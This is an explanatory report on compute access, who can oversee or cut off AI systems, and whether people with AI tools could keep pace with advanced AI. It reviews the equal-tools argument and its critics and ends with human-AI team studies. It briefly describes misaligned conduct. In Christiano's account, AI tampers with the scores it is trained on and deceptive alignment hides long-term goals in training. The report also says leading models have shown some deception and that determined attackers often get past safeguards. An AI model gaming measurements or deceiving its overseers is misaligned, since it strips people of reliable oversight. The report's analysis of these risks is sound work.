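# Could humans use the same hardware and tools as advanced AI? Access to compute and the balance of power between people and AI

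## What does it take to use an advanced AI system?

The artificial intelligence (AI) systems that now write software and answer legal questions run on specialised computer chips, which companies house by the thousand in very large buildings. "Compute" means the computing power of these chips and the time someone may run them. It comes up in a long-running argument about whether advanced AI might one day overpower people. One reply to that fear, which this report calls the equal-tools argument, is that people can use the same computers and programs as any AI system, so AI should be compared with people who have AI tools, not with people who lack them. Judging this argument requires some idea of what using an advanced AI system involves and who has a say over the machines.

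### Chips, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple calculations at once. The best-known examples are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium series. One manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the leading chips. Nvidia's H100 cost $34,000 when it was released in 2022, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI. Such a chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven. The heads of most major AI companies say they want more chips than they can get.

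A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models at a given date, needs many chips, so companies pack them into racks and fill data centres with the racks. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall that holds 72 GPUs and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times the power of a rack in an ordinary data centre. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips. The building supplies the electricity, the cooling and the connections that let thousands of chips work on one problem.

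Training a model means setting its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. During training, the model produces an output, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights to make the next error slightly smaller. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 500 trillion trillion operations. A 2024 iPad Pro would need about 400,000 years to perform that many, and in practice it wouldn't have enough memory to train the model.

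Inference means running the finished model. The weights no longer change, and the chips pass each request through them to produce an answer. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run, but a popular service produces an enormous number of answers. Newer "reasoning" systems also generate long chains of intermediate steps before they reply, so each answer takes more compute.

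Training and inference both consist largely of multiplying big blocks of numbers, so the same chips can do either. Google's TPUs handled both jobs on a single chip for years before the company announced a separate design for each (Quartz, 2026). Even the new designs overlap. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, presents one as better for training and the other as better for inference, but adds that both can run various workloads. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has described switching between the two jobs every day, in an account reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. DeepSeek used all the machines of its online service to answer users during the day, and moved some of them to research and training at night, when demand fell. A company that has just finished training a large model therefore already has machines that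 can run a great many copies of it.

Chips differ so much in speed that counting them is not very informative, so researchers convert the counts into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by an H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. (8-bit numbers are coarse, but good enough for much AI work.) Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

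H100-equivalents measure only peak arithmetic, which is a weakness for inference. Chips running a model often sit idle while waiting for data from memory, so memory speed is frequently the bottleneck, as Epoch AI points out. According to a November 2026 summary on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that work through many steps on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents are therefore a reasonable way to compare two companies' holdings, but a poorer guide to how much work each company could get out of its chips.

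### Four things that "the same hardware and tools" can mean

Someone who says that people have the same hardware and tools as an AI system might mean the chips, the weights, the software around the model, or permission to act in the world. A person can have one of these without the others.

A phone can run a small model, but according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), such devices are unlikely to suit the most powerful models, which need many chips with fast links between them. A person who wants to run a frontier model must therefore own or rent part of a data centre, or send requests to someone who does.

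Anyone with a model's weights and enough chips can run it. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, usually under a licence. Others keep the weights and sell hosted access, in which the model runs on machines belonging to its provider or a cloud company, and customers use it on that company's terms. These customers never have the weights and can lose access to the model overnight. Developers can also use a model within the company before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. This is called internal deployment, and outsiders have no access to the model during it.

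How useful a model is depends partly on the software around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access, content processing and connections to other applications. Developers use "scaffolding" to mean the software that gives a model a memory, a web browser or the means to run code. Two people with the same model weights and chips can get quite different amounts of useful work from them if only one has good scaffolding.

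Scaffolding also largely determines whether a system works as a tool or as an agent. Tool AI carries out a task that a person has set and returns the result for the person to judge. An agent pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and using other software. The same weights can be used for both, and many products fall between the two.

The remaining requirement is permission. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of Manus, an agent that can search the web, develop software and make purchases online. Manus can buy something only if somebody has given it a login and a means of payment. Banks, employers and website owners provide accounts, money and connections to other systems, and a download of the weights includes none of them. A human customer usually starts with an advantage because she has a bank account and can sign a contract, whereas the AI system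 has only what somebody lends it or what it manages to take.

### One request, there and back

Suppose a shop owner in New York asks a hosted assistant to find a cheaper supplier of cardboard boxes and draft an order, and the model runs in a data centre in Texas.

The request starts on her device. If that is a work computer, her employer could block the service or log her use of it. The app may also come from a different company than the model, and that company can refuse her request before it reaches the model's provider. Her internet company then carries the request. It could slow or cut the connection, or record that she contacted the service, although encryption normally hides the content. Distance adds little to the wait. Epoch AI estimates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a frontier model needs something like ten seconds to write a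 thousand words.

When a request arrives, the provider's software checks who sent it, whether they have paid, and how much they have already used the service. The provider can then refuse the request, limit how many requests the user can send, store what the user wrote, or close the account. A filter may also scan the text and block it before any model runs.

If the request gets through, the provider's software sends it to chips that already have the weights loaded. How long she waits and which model she gets depend on how many chips the provider has set aside for customers like her. Epoch AI expects that a chip shortage would raise the price of access to the strongest models and shift everyday users to smaller, cheaper ones, though it also expects efficiency gains to bring those smaller models up to the level of today's frontier models quickly.

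The model may then refuse, because its developer trained it to decline certain kinds of requests. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an update in the same series as the 2026 assessment, describes how developers combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in later monitoring, so that the failure of one does less damage. These safeguards stop casual users far more reliably than determined ones. In tests, sophisticated attackers who had ten attempts got past them about half the time.

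The model's provider often relies on another company to supply the chips. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that such compute providers could record how much computing each customer uses, verify who the customers are, restrict or cut off those that break the rules, and disable a system that has got out of control. These powers are less precise than those of the model's provider, because a cloud company that cuts off an AI developer ends the service for everybody who depends on that developer, including the shop owner. The electricity supplier could do much the same by cutting the power, but the service would continue until the backup generators ran out of fuel.

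To find suppliers, the model writes a query, and the software around it sends the query to a search engine. The results return to the chips as more text to process. The search engine and each website visited can block, slow down or log the request. The finished draft then passes through an output filter and goes back to New York, and the provider may keep a copy. The shop owner reads the draft and decides whether to send the order.

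So far she has used the system as a tool and makes the final decision herself. If she had given an agent her card and told it to buy the boxes, the cycle of model, software and outside service might have run dozens of times before she looked at the screen again. The supplier and her bank would then have been the last parties able to stop the purchase.

If she ran an open-weight model on her own chips, she would no longer depend on most of these people. No provider could close her account or read her requests, and the developer could not recall the weights. She would still depend on her power supply and on the outside services the system has to reach, and she would have to pay for the chips.

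### Owning, renting, directing and checking

A stored AI model is a file that does nothing until somebody loads it onto chips. In ordinary operation, an AI system "uses" chips only in the sense that it runs on those somebody has assigned to it, which has little in common with how a company uses chips. An agent may start further jobs if a person has given it an account with a cloud company, but that person has then assigned the chips indirectly. Whether a system could obtain chips that nobody meant it to have is a separate and harder question.

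One person or firm rarely assigns the chips alone. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading frontier developers (companies that make frontier models), rent the vast majority of the chips they use from cloud companies. They rent mainly from hyperscalers, the handful of very large cloud and data-centre companies that own most of the world's AI compute. This is why Epoch AI publishes separate estimates for the compute that companies own and the compute that AI developers use, as its *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains. *Compute at Scale* (2023) notes that a data centre's customers may also rent out their compute in turn. Microsoft, for example, owns a huge amount of compute but also rents some from smaller cloud companies and rents it out to its own customers.

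Directing the chips means deciding what they compute. A tenant normally directs the chips it rents, within the terms of the contract, and the shop owner directs a few seconds' worth of computation. Even when one company owns everything, that doesn't settle who directs the chips. Google divides its chips between its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers, so nobody can tell from the company's total how much compute the laboratory gets. When a person uses an agent, the person chooses the goal and the system chooses the steps, so some of the directing is done by a system that neither owns nor rents anything.

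Checking means finding out what the chips did and whether that matches what somebody claimed. Owning the chips does not guarantee the ability to do this. Heim and colleagues think that a compute provider can probably tell, from billing records and basic data about its hardware, whether a customer is training a large model or running one, and how much compute the work used. Without direct access to the customer's code and data, the provider cannot tell what went into the training or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. People outside both companies know even less. Epoch AI says that outsiders often do not know for sure who is using the compute in a data centre once it is running, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that especially little is publicly known about models deployed internally. In principle, an auditor with the right access could check work on chips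 it does not own.

### Two comparisons under one phrase

People who ask whether humans could use the same hardware and tools as advanced AI may be making either of two comparisons. The first is between people and AI systems, and concerns whether people with AI tools could compete successfully with a system that pursued aims they did not share. The second is between people with a lot of compute and people with little. The shop owner uses the same kind of technology as a company that can put a hundred thousand chips on one problem, but she uses very little of it, and on terms that somebody else wrote.

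The balance of power among people is easy to confuse with the balance between people and AI systems because both involve access to compute, but the two need separate answers. If every AI system did exactly as its operators wished, people would have nothing to fear from the systems' own aims, but whoever controlled the most chips would have the most AI labour at their command. If everyone had an equal share of compute, no one could run more AI than anyone else, but people who have to read, judge and approve each step might still be unable to keep up with AI systems that act without waiting for them.

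## Why do some argue that people with AI tools could keep pace with AI?

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman (2022) make the equal-tools argument by contrasting chess with the rest of life. The best human chess players have no chance against software on an ordinary laptop, but outside chess tournaments people can use software too. A hostile AI system would therefore have to be more powerful than future people with their tools, which is much harder than being more powerful than people today.

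### Two firms

Barak and Edelman divide AI systems by the kind of goal they pursue. A short-term goal leads to a result that people can judge on its own merits, such as a won chess game, software that passes certain tests, or a design for a bridge that has to carry a given load. A long-term goal, such as increasing a country's output over a generation, calls for a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until someone carries it out. "Short-term AI" includes both tool AI and systems that act on their own, such as those that drive cars or trade shares. Long-term AI would make plans as large as taking over the world, which might involve founding companies to raise money, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories in secret.

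Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. Both can fill their engineering departments with AI, so the main difference is who sets the strategy. The human chief executive can ask an AI adviser to simulate a decision, and the adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share. It has to explain this advice in terms of something she can measure, and she makes the decision. An AI chief executive might instead pick a strategy that has no short explanation, just as a chess program may sacrifice its queen based on an enormous tree of possible replies. The firm would have to follow the strategy on trust, perhaps for years, before it saw any benefit. Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would agree to this, and see little or no evidence that such elaborate strategies work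 in the real world.

The human-led firm keeps up only if several things are true:

- It can get short-term AI about as good as its rival's.
- Short-term AI does most of the useful work, so a firm without long-term AI does not fall badly behind.
- Planning years ahead brings little extra advantage, even to a planner far more intelligent than any human.
- The short-term systems do what the firm asks and do not acquire long-term goals of their own.

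These are all empirical claims, and Barak and Edelman say they have not proved their case and only think it more likely true than false. People's access to equally good AI depends on who owns the chips and who sells the models. When a developer keeps its best model for internal use, people outside the company do not have equally good AI.

The claim that AI is most useful for short-term work has held up well since 2022, at least in software. When AI could not replace a software engineer, Barak and Edelman predicted that an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), an essay that rejects most of the optimists' case, some companies now write very little code by hand, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has written about 90% of its own code. However, these agents make it harder to separate short-term from long-term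 work. One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected that a great software engineer needs a long-term plan early in a project to get the design right, while many companies plan no further ahead than the next quarter. It is not at all clear how much more an agent that can plan a large program would have to learn before it could plan a business.

### How far ahead can anyone plan?

Barak and Edelman discount the AI chief executive mainly because forecasts get worse the further ahead they reach, and beyond some point extra intelligence stops helping. Their main example is the weather. A forecaster with a huge computer easily beats a simple rule for the next few days. Further ahead, the advantage shrinks until the computer does no better than a crude baseline such as the average for the time of year, because small errors in the starting measurements grow. If an error doubled every two days,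 instruments a thousand times as precise would add only about 20 days of useful forecast, since ten doublings multiply an error by roughly a thousand. Another thousandfold improvement would add another 20 days.

Companies and countries contain many people who are hard to predict and who react to one another, so Barak and Edelman expect forecasts about them to become less accurate over time in much the same way. They claim that small differences at the start matter a great deal, but not that an economy meets the formal definition of a chaotic system. They also draw on the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's advice to focus on questions of middling difficulty, because simple rules answer the easy ones and nobody can do better than chance on the impenetrable ones. On this view, AI's advantage over a human strategist is greatest over fairly short horizons and fades after that.

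Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, replied that this misapplies chaos theory. The standard result concerns systems that stay within fixed bounds, which gradually lose all trace of their starting point and settle into a stable spread of outcomes. Wealth and technology have no upper bound near enough to matter here, and economic growth has continued for a long time without settling down. Barak answered that one can split such a process into a predictable trend and a chaotic part. He argued that a fairly simple rule captures the trend best, because complicated rules are more sensitive to noise, and over the long run the chaotic part is only noise.

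Barak's answer may well be right about forecasting, but power does not depend only on forecasting. Suppose two equally large firms both know the simple rule that reinvested profits compound. One grows by 5% a year, while the other makes slightly better decisions each week and grows by 7%. After 30 years, the faster-growing firm is almost 1.8 times the size of its rival, and neither had to predict anything 30 years ahead. A reader's comment on the essay *Superintelligence is not omniscience* makes a related point about pinball. An expert player cannot predict for long where the ball will go, so she tries to keep it in the parts of the table where she can control it.

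Another critic of Barak and Edelman pointed out that a hostile AI system with no special talent for strategy could stick to short, simple plans in fields where it does have an advantage, such as breaking into computer networks. Barak told Kosoy that he regards hacking as a well-specified job, because people catalogue and score security flaws and anyone can check whether an attack works. Short-term AI could therefore do it, and could do it for the defenders as well. He and Edelman hope that people with such tools will greatly extend the use of formally verified software, which comes with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. This answer is reasonable if the defenders finish before the attacker starts, but the outcome then depends on speed rather than on the limits of long-range planning.

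### What do the test scores of executives show?

Barak and Edelman also reproduce the average scores of Swedish men in several elite jobs on the army's cognitive test, using data that Dal Bó and colleagues had compiled by occupation.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
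| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 | 513 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

Every group of leaders in the table earns more but scores lower than every group of professionals. Barak and Edelman think AI's main advantage is processing large amounts of information quickly, a skill that such tests roughly measure in humans. They argue that if this skill were the key to running companies or countries, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean.

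This inference is weaker than it looks because, as another critic pointed out, selection for other traits would lower leaders' scores even if intelligence helped at every level. Suppose that success as a leader depended equally on four unrelated traits, one of them intelligence, and that companies chose people three standard deviations above the mean on the four combined. Those people would average only 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on intelligence, even though an extra point of intelligence would help them as much as an extra point of any other trait. Companies have to choose among the people who exist, and very few are exceptional in four ways at once, a shortage that an AI developer does not face.

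Barak did not deny that some people have a talent for leadership, though he thought the best leaders also owed something to their particular character. He and Edelman had considered whether companies would do better with cleverer chief executives, and found it implausible given how much companies already pay them. But in their own table, the average score of chief executives rises with the size of the firm, from 5.8 to 6.7, which counts against their view. All of these groups also lie between 0.4 and 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, so we can learn very little from the data about a system far outside the human range.

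### Will the tools remain tools?

Even if long-range planning were worth little, people would still need tools that do not work against them. Barak and Edelman expect developers to go on training AI mainly on short tasks, partly because long tasks give a system so little to learn from. If a system gets its reward only at the end and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, it will finish a 100-step task about 37% of the time, but a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts. This obstacle seemed larger in 2022, when training by trial and reward had worked mainly in games, than it does now that coding agents complete many-step jobs. However, coding jobs end with tests that somebody can run, unlike a ten-year business strategy.

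Barak and Edelman also claim that training on short tasks will not reliably produce long-term goals unless those goals help with the tasks. They imagine an AI software developer that also writes the tests for its own later work. In theory, it could write a faulty test, accepting a low score now to get high scores later. But its training rewarded each task separately and never rewarded giving up a score now for higher ones later, so they see no reason to expect it to do this.

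Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has also asked whether people could copy the strategies of an unaligned AI, found the essay reasonable but this part unconvincing. He described two ways short tasks could lead to long-term goals. The first begins with a business owner who wants her AI system to write good code. She could have someone review the code, but she gets better results by running it and scoring what happens. A system that learns from such scores may learn to tamper with whatever she measures. She would naturally respond by waiting longer before she scores it, and each longer wait trains the system to pursue results over a longer period. Christiano thought the same thing could happen across a whole economy.

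His second route is deceptive alignment. A system might happen to acquire a long-term goal during training. Training changes systems that score badly, so a system that "wants" to keep its goal has a reason to score well. Very many long-term goals would lead to high scores this way, but the only short-term goal that reliably does so is scoring well. The owner could not easily tell the difference by watching the system, because it behaves well in training either way.

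In a footnote, Barak and Edelman had already conceded that training in short episodes might produce long-term goals by accident. They thought preventing this would be easier than giving a long-term AI the right goals, and Barak asked Kosoy how a system would acquire long-term goals. The argument has become harder to dismiss since then, because even optimists acknowledge that leading models have shown some deception. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, regard this as an engineering problem for developers to address before and after release. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that it may not be solvable. A model that deceives its users does not necessarily have a goal that lasts for years, so deceptive alignment in Christiano's full sense remains speculative. But people can no longer assume that their tools are honest, and recent systems have cast more doubt on this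 premise than on any of the others.

A tool can also fail its user without having any goals. Another critic of Barak and Edelman supposed that the human and the long-term AI each have a copy of ChatGPT. ChatGPT does not always do what its user wants, which makes it less useful than its abilities would suggest. If the long-term AI can do the same work itself, without having to get another program to do it, then the two sides do not have equal tools even though they have the same software.

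Barak and Edelman's best answer to this is that checking a solution is generally easier than finding one. Quantum mechanics took several scientific revolutions to discover, yet undergraduates can learn it. A person may therefore be able to check an AI system's work even if she could never have produced it herself. This is a good answer for a mathematical proof or a program with tests, but it does not help much with a long-term strategy, because they define such a strategy as one that nobody can assess with confidence in advance.

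### A person with a tool, and an agent

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) compares people and AI systems task by task and argues that "human level" changes as people get better tools. An AI agent that made pictures would work much faster than an artist of 2015, but it might hardly be faster than an artist of late 2022, who could use an image generator. If people keep getting tool versions of whatever AI can do, AI agents may never have an overwhelming advantage at the tasks that matter.

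Grace sees three advantages that an agent might keep over a person with a tool. First, there might be no equivalent tool, for instance if training at a certain level of ability always produced an agent. Second, an agent can make every small choice with the final goal in view, while a tool that does one part of a job works without information about the overall goal. Third, an agent does not have to stop and pick up the tool. Someone who can multiply quickly in her head does so more often than someone who has to get out a calculator.

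She is unsure how much the first two matter, and she thinks the convenience of a built-in ability matters mainly for brief, unimportant tasks. Quick mental arithmetic might help someone buy cheaper groceries, but it helps little with a large financial decision, where fetching a calculator is well worth the effort. However, large tasks often consist of many small ones. If an agent takes 2,000 steps to finish a piece of software and a person spends 30 seconds approving each step, the approvals add almost 17 hours to the job. The person can save time by approving fewer steps, but then they are no longer using the system as a tool. Coding agents have made this a practical problem, and only trials of people working with AI can measure how much the delay matters.

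Grace argues that a smaller gap between agents and people with tools would put less pressure on people to hand over control. Loss of control would then be slower, and governments could offset it by subsidising human involvement or putting AI systems at a disadvantage in the economy. She does not claim that people with tools would outperform agents, and she allows that agents might have an overwhelming advantage after all. Even in the hopeful case, she expects agents to do substantially better in rapid dealings with people and in fast-changing strategic situations. That is a large exception, because a struggle for power is likely to involve both. She also observes that the value of greater skill in a contest does not level off while the opponent keeps competing, since what counts is being better than the opponent. The diminishing returns that Barak and Edelman describe may therefore apply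 to forecasting but not to direct competition between people and AI systems.

Trust gives people one advantage that does not depend on skill. Employers do not understand AI systems well enough to know their values, so Grace expects employers to favour people with AI tools wherever trust matters and an AI agent is not hugely better. Anyone who wants power needs other people's cooperation, and an agent that nobody trusts would find that cooperation harder to get.

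### Does human power come from tools?

Grace disputes the historical claim, common in introductions to AI risk, that people dominate other animals because people are more intelligent, and that a more intelligent machine would therefore dominate people. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice might struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can have drinks, furniture and electronics sent from across the oceans. Bob's power comes from knowledge and institutions that other people built up over a very long time. For the same reason, a machine somewhat smarter than one person should not be expected to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann involved. However, Grace cautions that AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing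 society's knowledge and at coordinating with each other.

Narayanan and Kapoor go further, in a passage that *AI is Not Normal Technology* quotes in order to dispute it. They argue that power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, is what matters in judging the effects of AI, and they trace human power to technology. Human intelligence is special, in their view, because people can use tools and absorb other intelligences into their own. They therefore see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who act with its help. Later that year, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor added that advances in AI will often improve human abilities too, so they can raise the performance of both people and AI when the two are compared.

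*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that this is "approximately true by construction". If we measure a person together with an AI system, every improvement in the system counts as an improvement in the person. AI systems can also already use tools, and they may be able to absorb other intelligences more literally than people can. The objection to the definition seems correct. By Narayanan and Kapoor's measure, a person who copies every move a chess program suggests is exactly as good at chess as the program. They accept that the person in such a team can hardly do better than defer to the program, but they attribute this to how fast computers search through moves and do not expect it in most other fields.

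*AI is Not Normal Technology* gives protein structure prediction as a counterexample, a problem that did not depend on speed. According to the paper, human efforts had stalled at about 40% accuracy before the AI program AlphaFold reached about 90%. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people in many fields already perform close to the best possible level. It weakens the equal-tools argument much less, because biologists can use AlphaFold, and Barak and Edelman explicitly include protein-folding programs among the tools available to humans.

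The definition also leaves open who makes the decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay in charge, with more and more human work consisting of controlling AI, and they think such control is possible even over systems that do not share human values. But *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a forum post about an interview with Narayanan, says he describes a future in which human chief executives can leave most or all of the big decisions to AI. If that reading is fair, Barak and Edelman's two firms would be very similar, except that a person would sign the documents at one of them.

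Narayanan and Kapoor also make predictions that do not depend on a definition. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In the *Guide*, they explain that forecasting is unlike chess because experts with fairly simple tools already extract almost everything the data can offer.

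*AI is Not Normal Technology* describes both predictions as "already being falsified", which overstates the evidence. On forecasting, it cites the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that language models have passed the median member of the public but remain about 20% behind the best human forecasters, with parity projected for mid-2027. Parity would be consistent with the prediction. Only a clear lead over good teams with software would refute it, and such a lead would also be evidence against Barak and Edelman's claim about diminishing returns. On persuasion, the essay cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than people in most one-to-one debates. But people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, and the prediction is about persuading people to act against their own interest. The essay also mentions suicides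 that followed conversations with chatbots. These are closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, though they involve no comparison with human persuaders.

Critics who expect AI to improve itself regard much of this evidence as temporary. Scott Alexander, in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and emerge so capable that present estimates of its limits will no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the systems, so better technical design would not remove them, but they admit in the *Guide* that they are more likely to be wrong if such a loop occurs. Barak and Edelman also expect physical limits. If an AI system's performance depends mostly on its data and computing power, it can improve only to a limited extent by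 rewriting its own software, and after that it will need more hardware.

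## How do people with AI tools compare with AI working alone?

Chess players were trying out the idea behind the equal-tools argument in the 1990s. In 1998, Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in which each could consult a computer. In 2005, an online tournament allowed any combination of people and machines, and two American amateurs with three ordinary computers finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers to win it. Kasparov later attributed their win to their skill at getting their programs to look deeply into the right positions. Teams of people and computers became known as centaurs.

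Centaurs, teams of a person and a chess program, lost their advantage as the programs improved. The programs are now so strong that a person who overrules one usually picks a worse move. To tell whether another field has reached that point, researchers need to score the person alone, the AI system alone and the two together on the same task. Many studies don't test the AI system alone, because an employer buying software mostly wants to know whether it helps the staff.

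### What a hundred experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that reported scores for people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. It compares results across tasks using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, this means the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, with a g of −0.23.

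The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI system performed better alone. When people did, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the system did, adding a person made performance worse than the system's alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI system 73% and the two together 69%. At classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the system 73% and the two together 90%.

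Someone who accepted the system's verdict on a random 78% of the hotel reviews and used her own judgment on the rest would also score 69%, so the participants' sense of when to trust the system seems to have added nothing. In the bird task, randomly mixing answers that were 73% accurate with answers that were 81% accurate could not produce 90% accuracy, so people must have been good at telling which of the system's answers to reject.

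Most of these experiments tested older AI, and the negative result is less certain for newer systems. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken by themselves, show no overall effect. However, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update of the meta-analysis, again finds that people with AI do better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two does better alone (g = −0.35). The first figure is based on 1,955 measurements and the second on only 171, because few studies test the AI system by itself.

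### Doctors and written cases

Medicine has some of the clearest comparisons with recent models. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, half with a language model and half with only their usual resources. The two groups' scores hardly differed, while the model working alone scored 16 percentage points above the physicians without it. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* cautions that the comparison with the model alone was exploratory, and that the trial could not rule out that using the model raised physicians' scores by up to 8 points or lowered them by up to 4.

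A better way of working together can close much of the gap between clinicians and AI working alone. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and the model each gave an independent opinion, and the model then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians who worked this way scored 82% when they went first and 85% when the model did, compared with 75% for clinicians using traditional resources. The model alone scored 90%. The difference between the teams and the model was not statistically significant, so the trial does not establish that the clinicians made the model's answers worse, but it also gives no sign that they improved them.

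| Task | Person without AI | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Diagnosis, 50 physicians | 74% | 16 points above physicians without AI | 76% |
| Diagnosis, 70 clinicians | 75% | 90% | 82–85% |

Written cases favour the model because somebody has already examined the patient and decided which facts belong in the file. Live care is harder to study, and the largest trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, has no AI-only group. It followed 9,691 patients at 16 facilities in Kenya. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinical officers had AI help and 2.0% of the others, a difference that was not significant after adjustment. A model that does well on written cases may therefore add little in a clinic, where most patients recover anyway and a clinician may lack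 the right information or medicine.

### Twice as much code, and less human review

Software companies have gone further than hospitals in handing work to AI. Programmers submit each change to a program as a "pull request", which a colleague usually reviews before it becomes part of the product. In June 2025, a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of doubling completed pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at the company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

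The average active developer went from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month, or 2.09 times as many. Other changes at the company may explain part of this increase. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month, their main estimate was 1.46 times. The exact size of the effect remains uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. It also helped that the company paid for unlimited AI use and had many new projects, since the gain in older code was small and not statistically significant.

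Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers left a written comment on 39% of pull requests before the change and 21% after it. These figures imply that people commented on perhaps 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, but that roughly nine times as many went through without review by a second person.

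This did not cause an obvious drop in quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. He and his colleagues warn that these measures miss defects that take longer to appear, as well as code that becomes harder to maintain. Their study has no AI-only group, but it shows how a company can drift towards letting AI work alone. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written, and for many of them the only person who might have read the code was the developer who had asked for it.

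Other projects show a similar, though less uniform, pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, people reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor. Among people who operate fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%. That group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use, so the agents cannot explain all of the difference.

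### Research that agents could not finish

More output is useful only if somebody knows what to produce. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional money for chips, and web access. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

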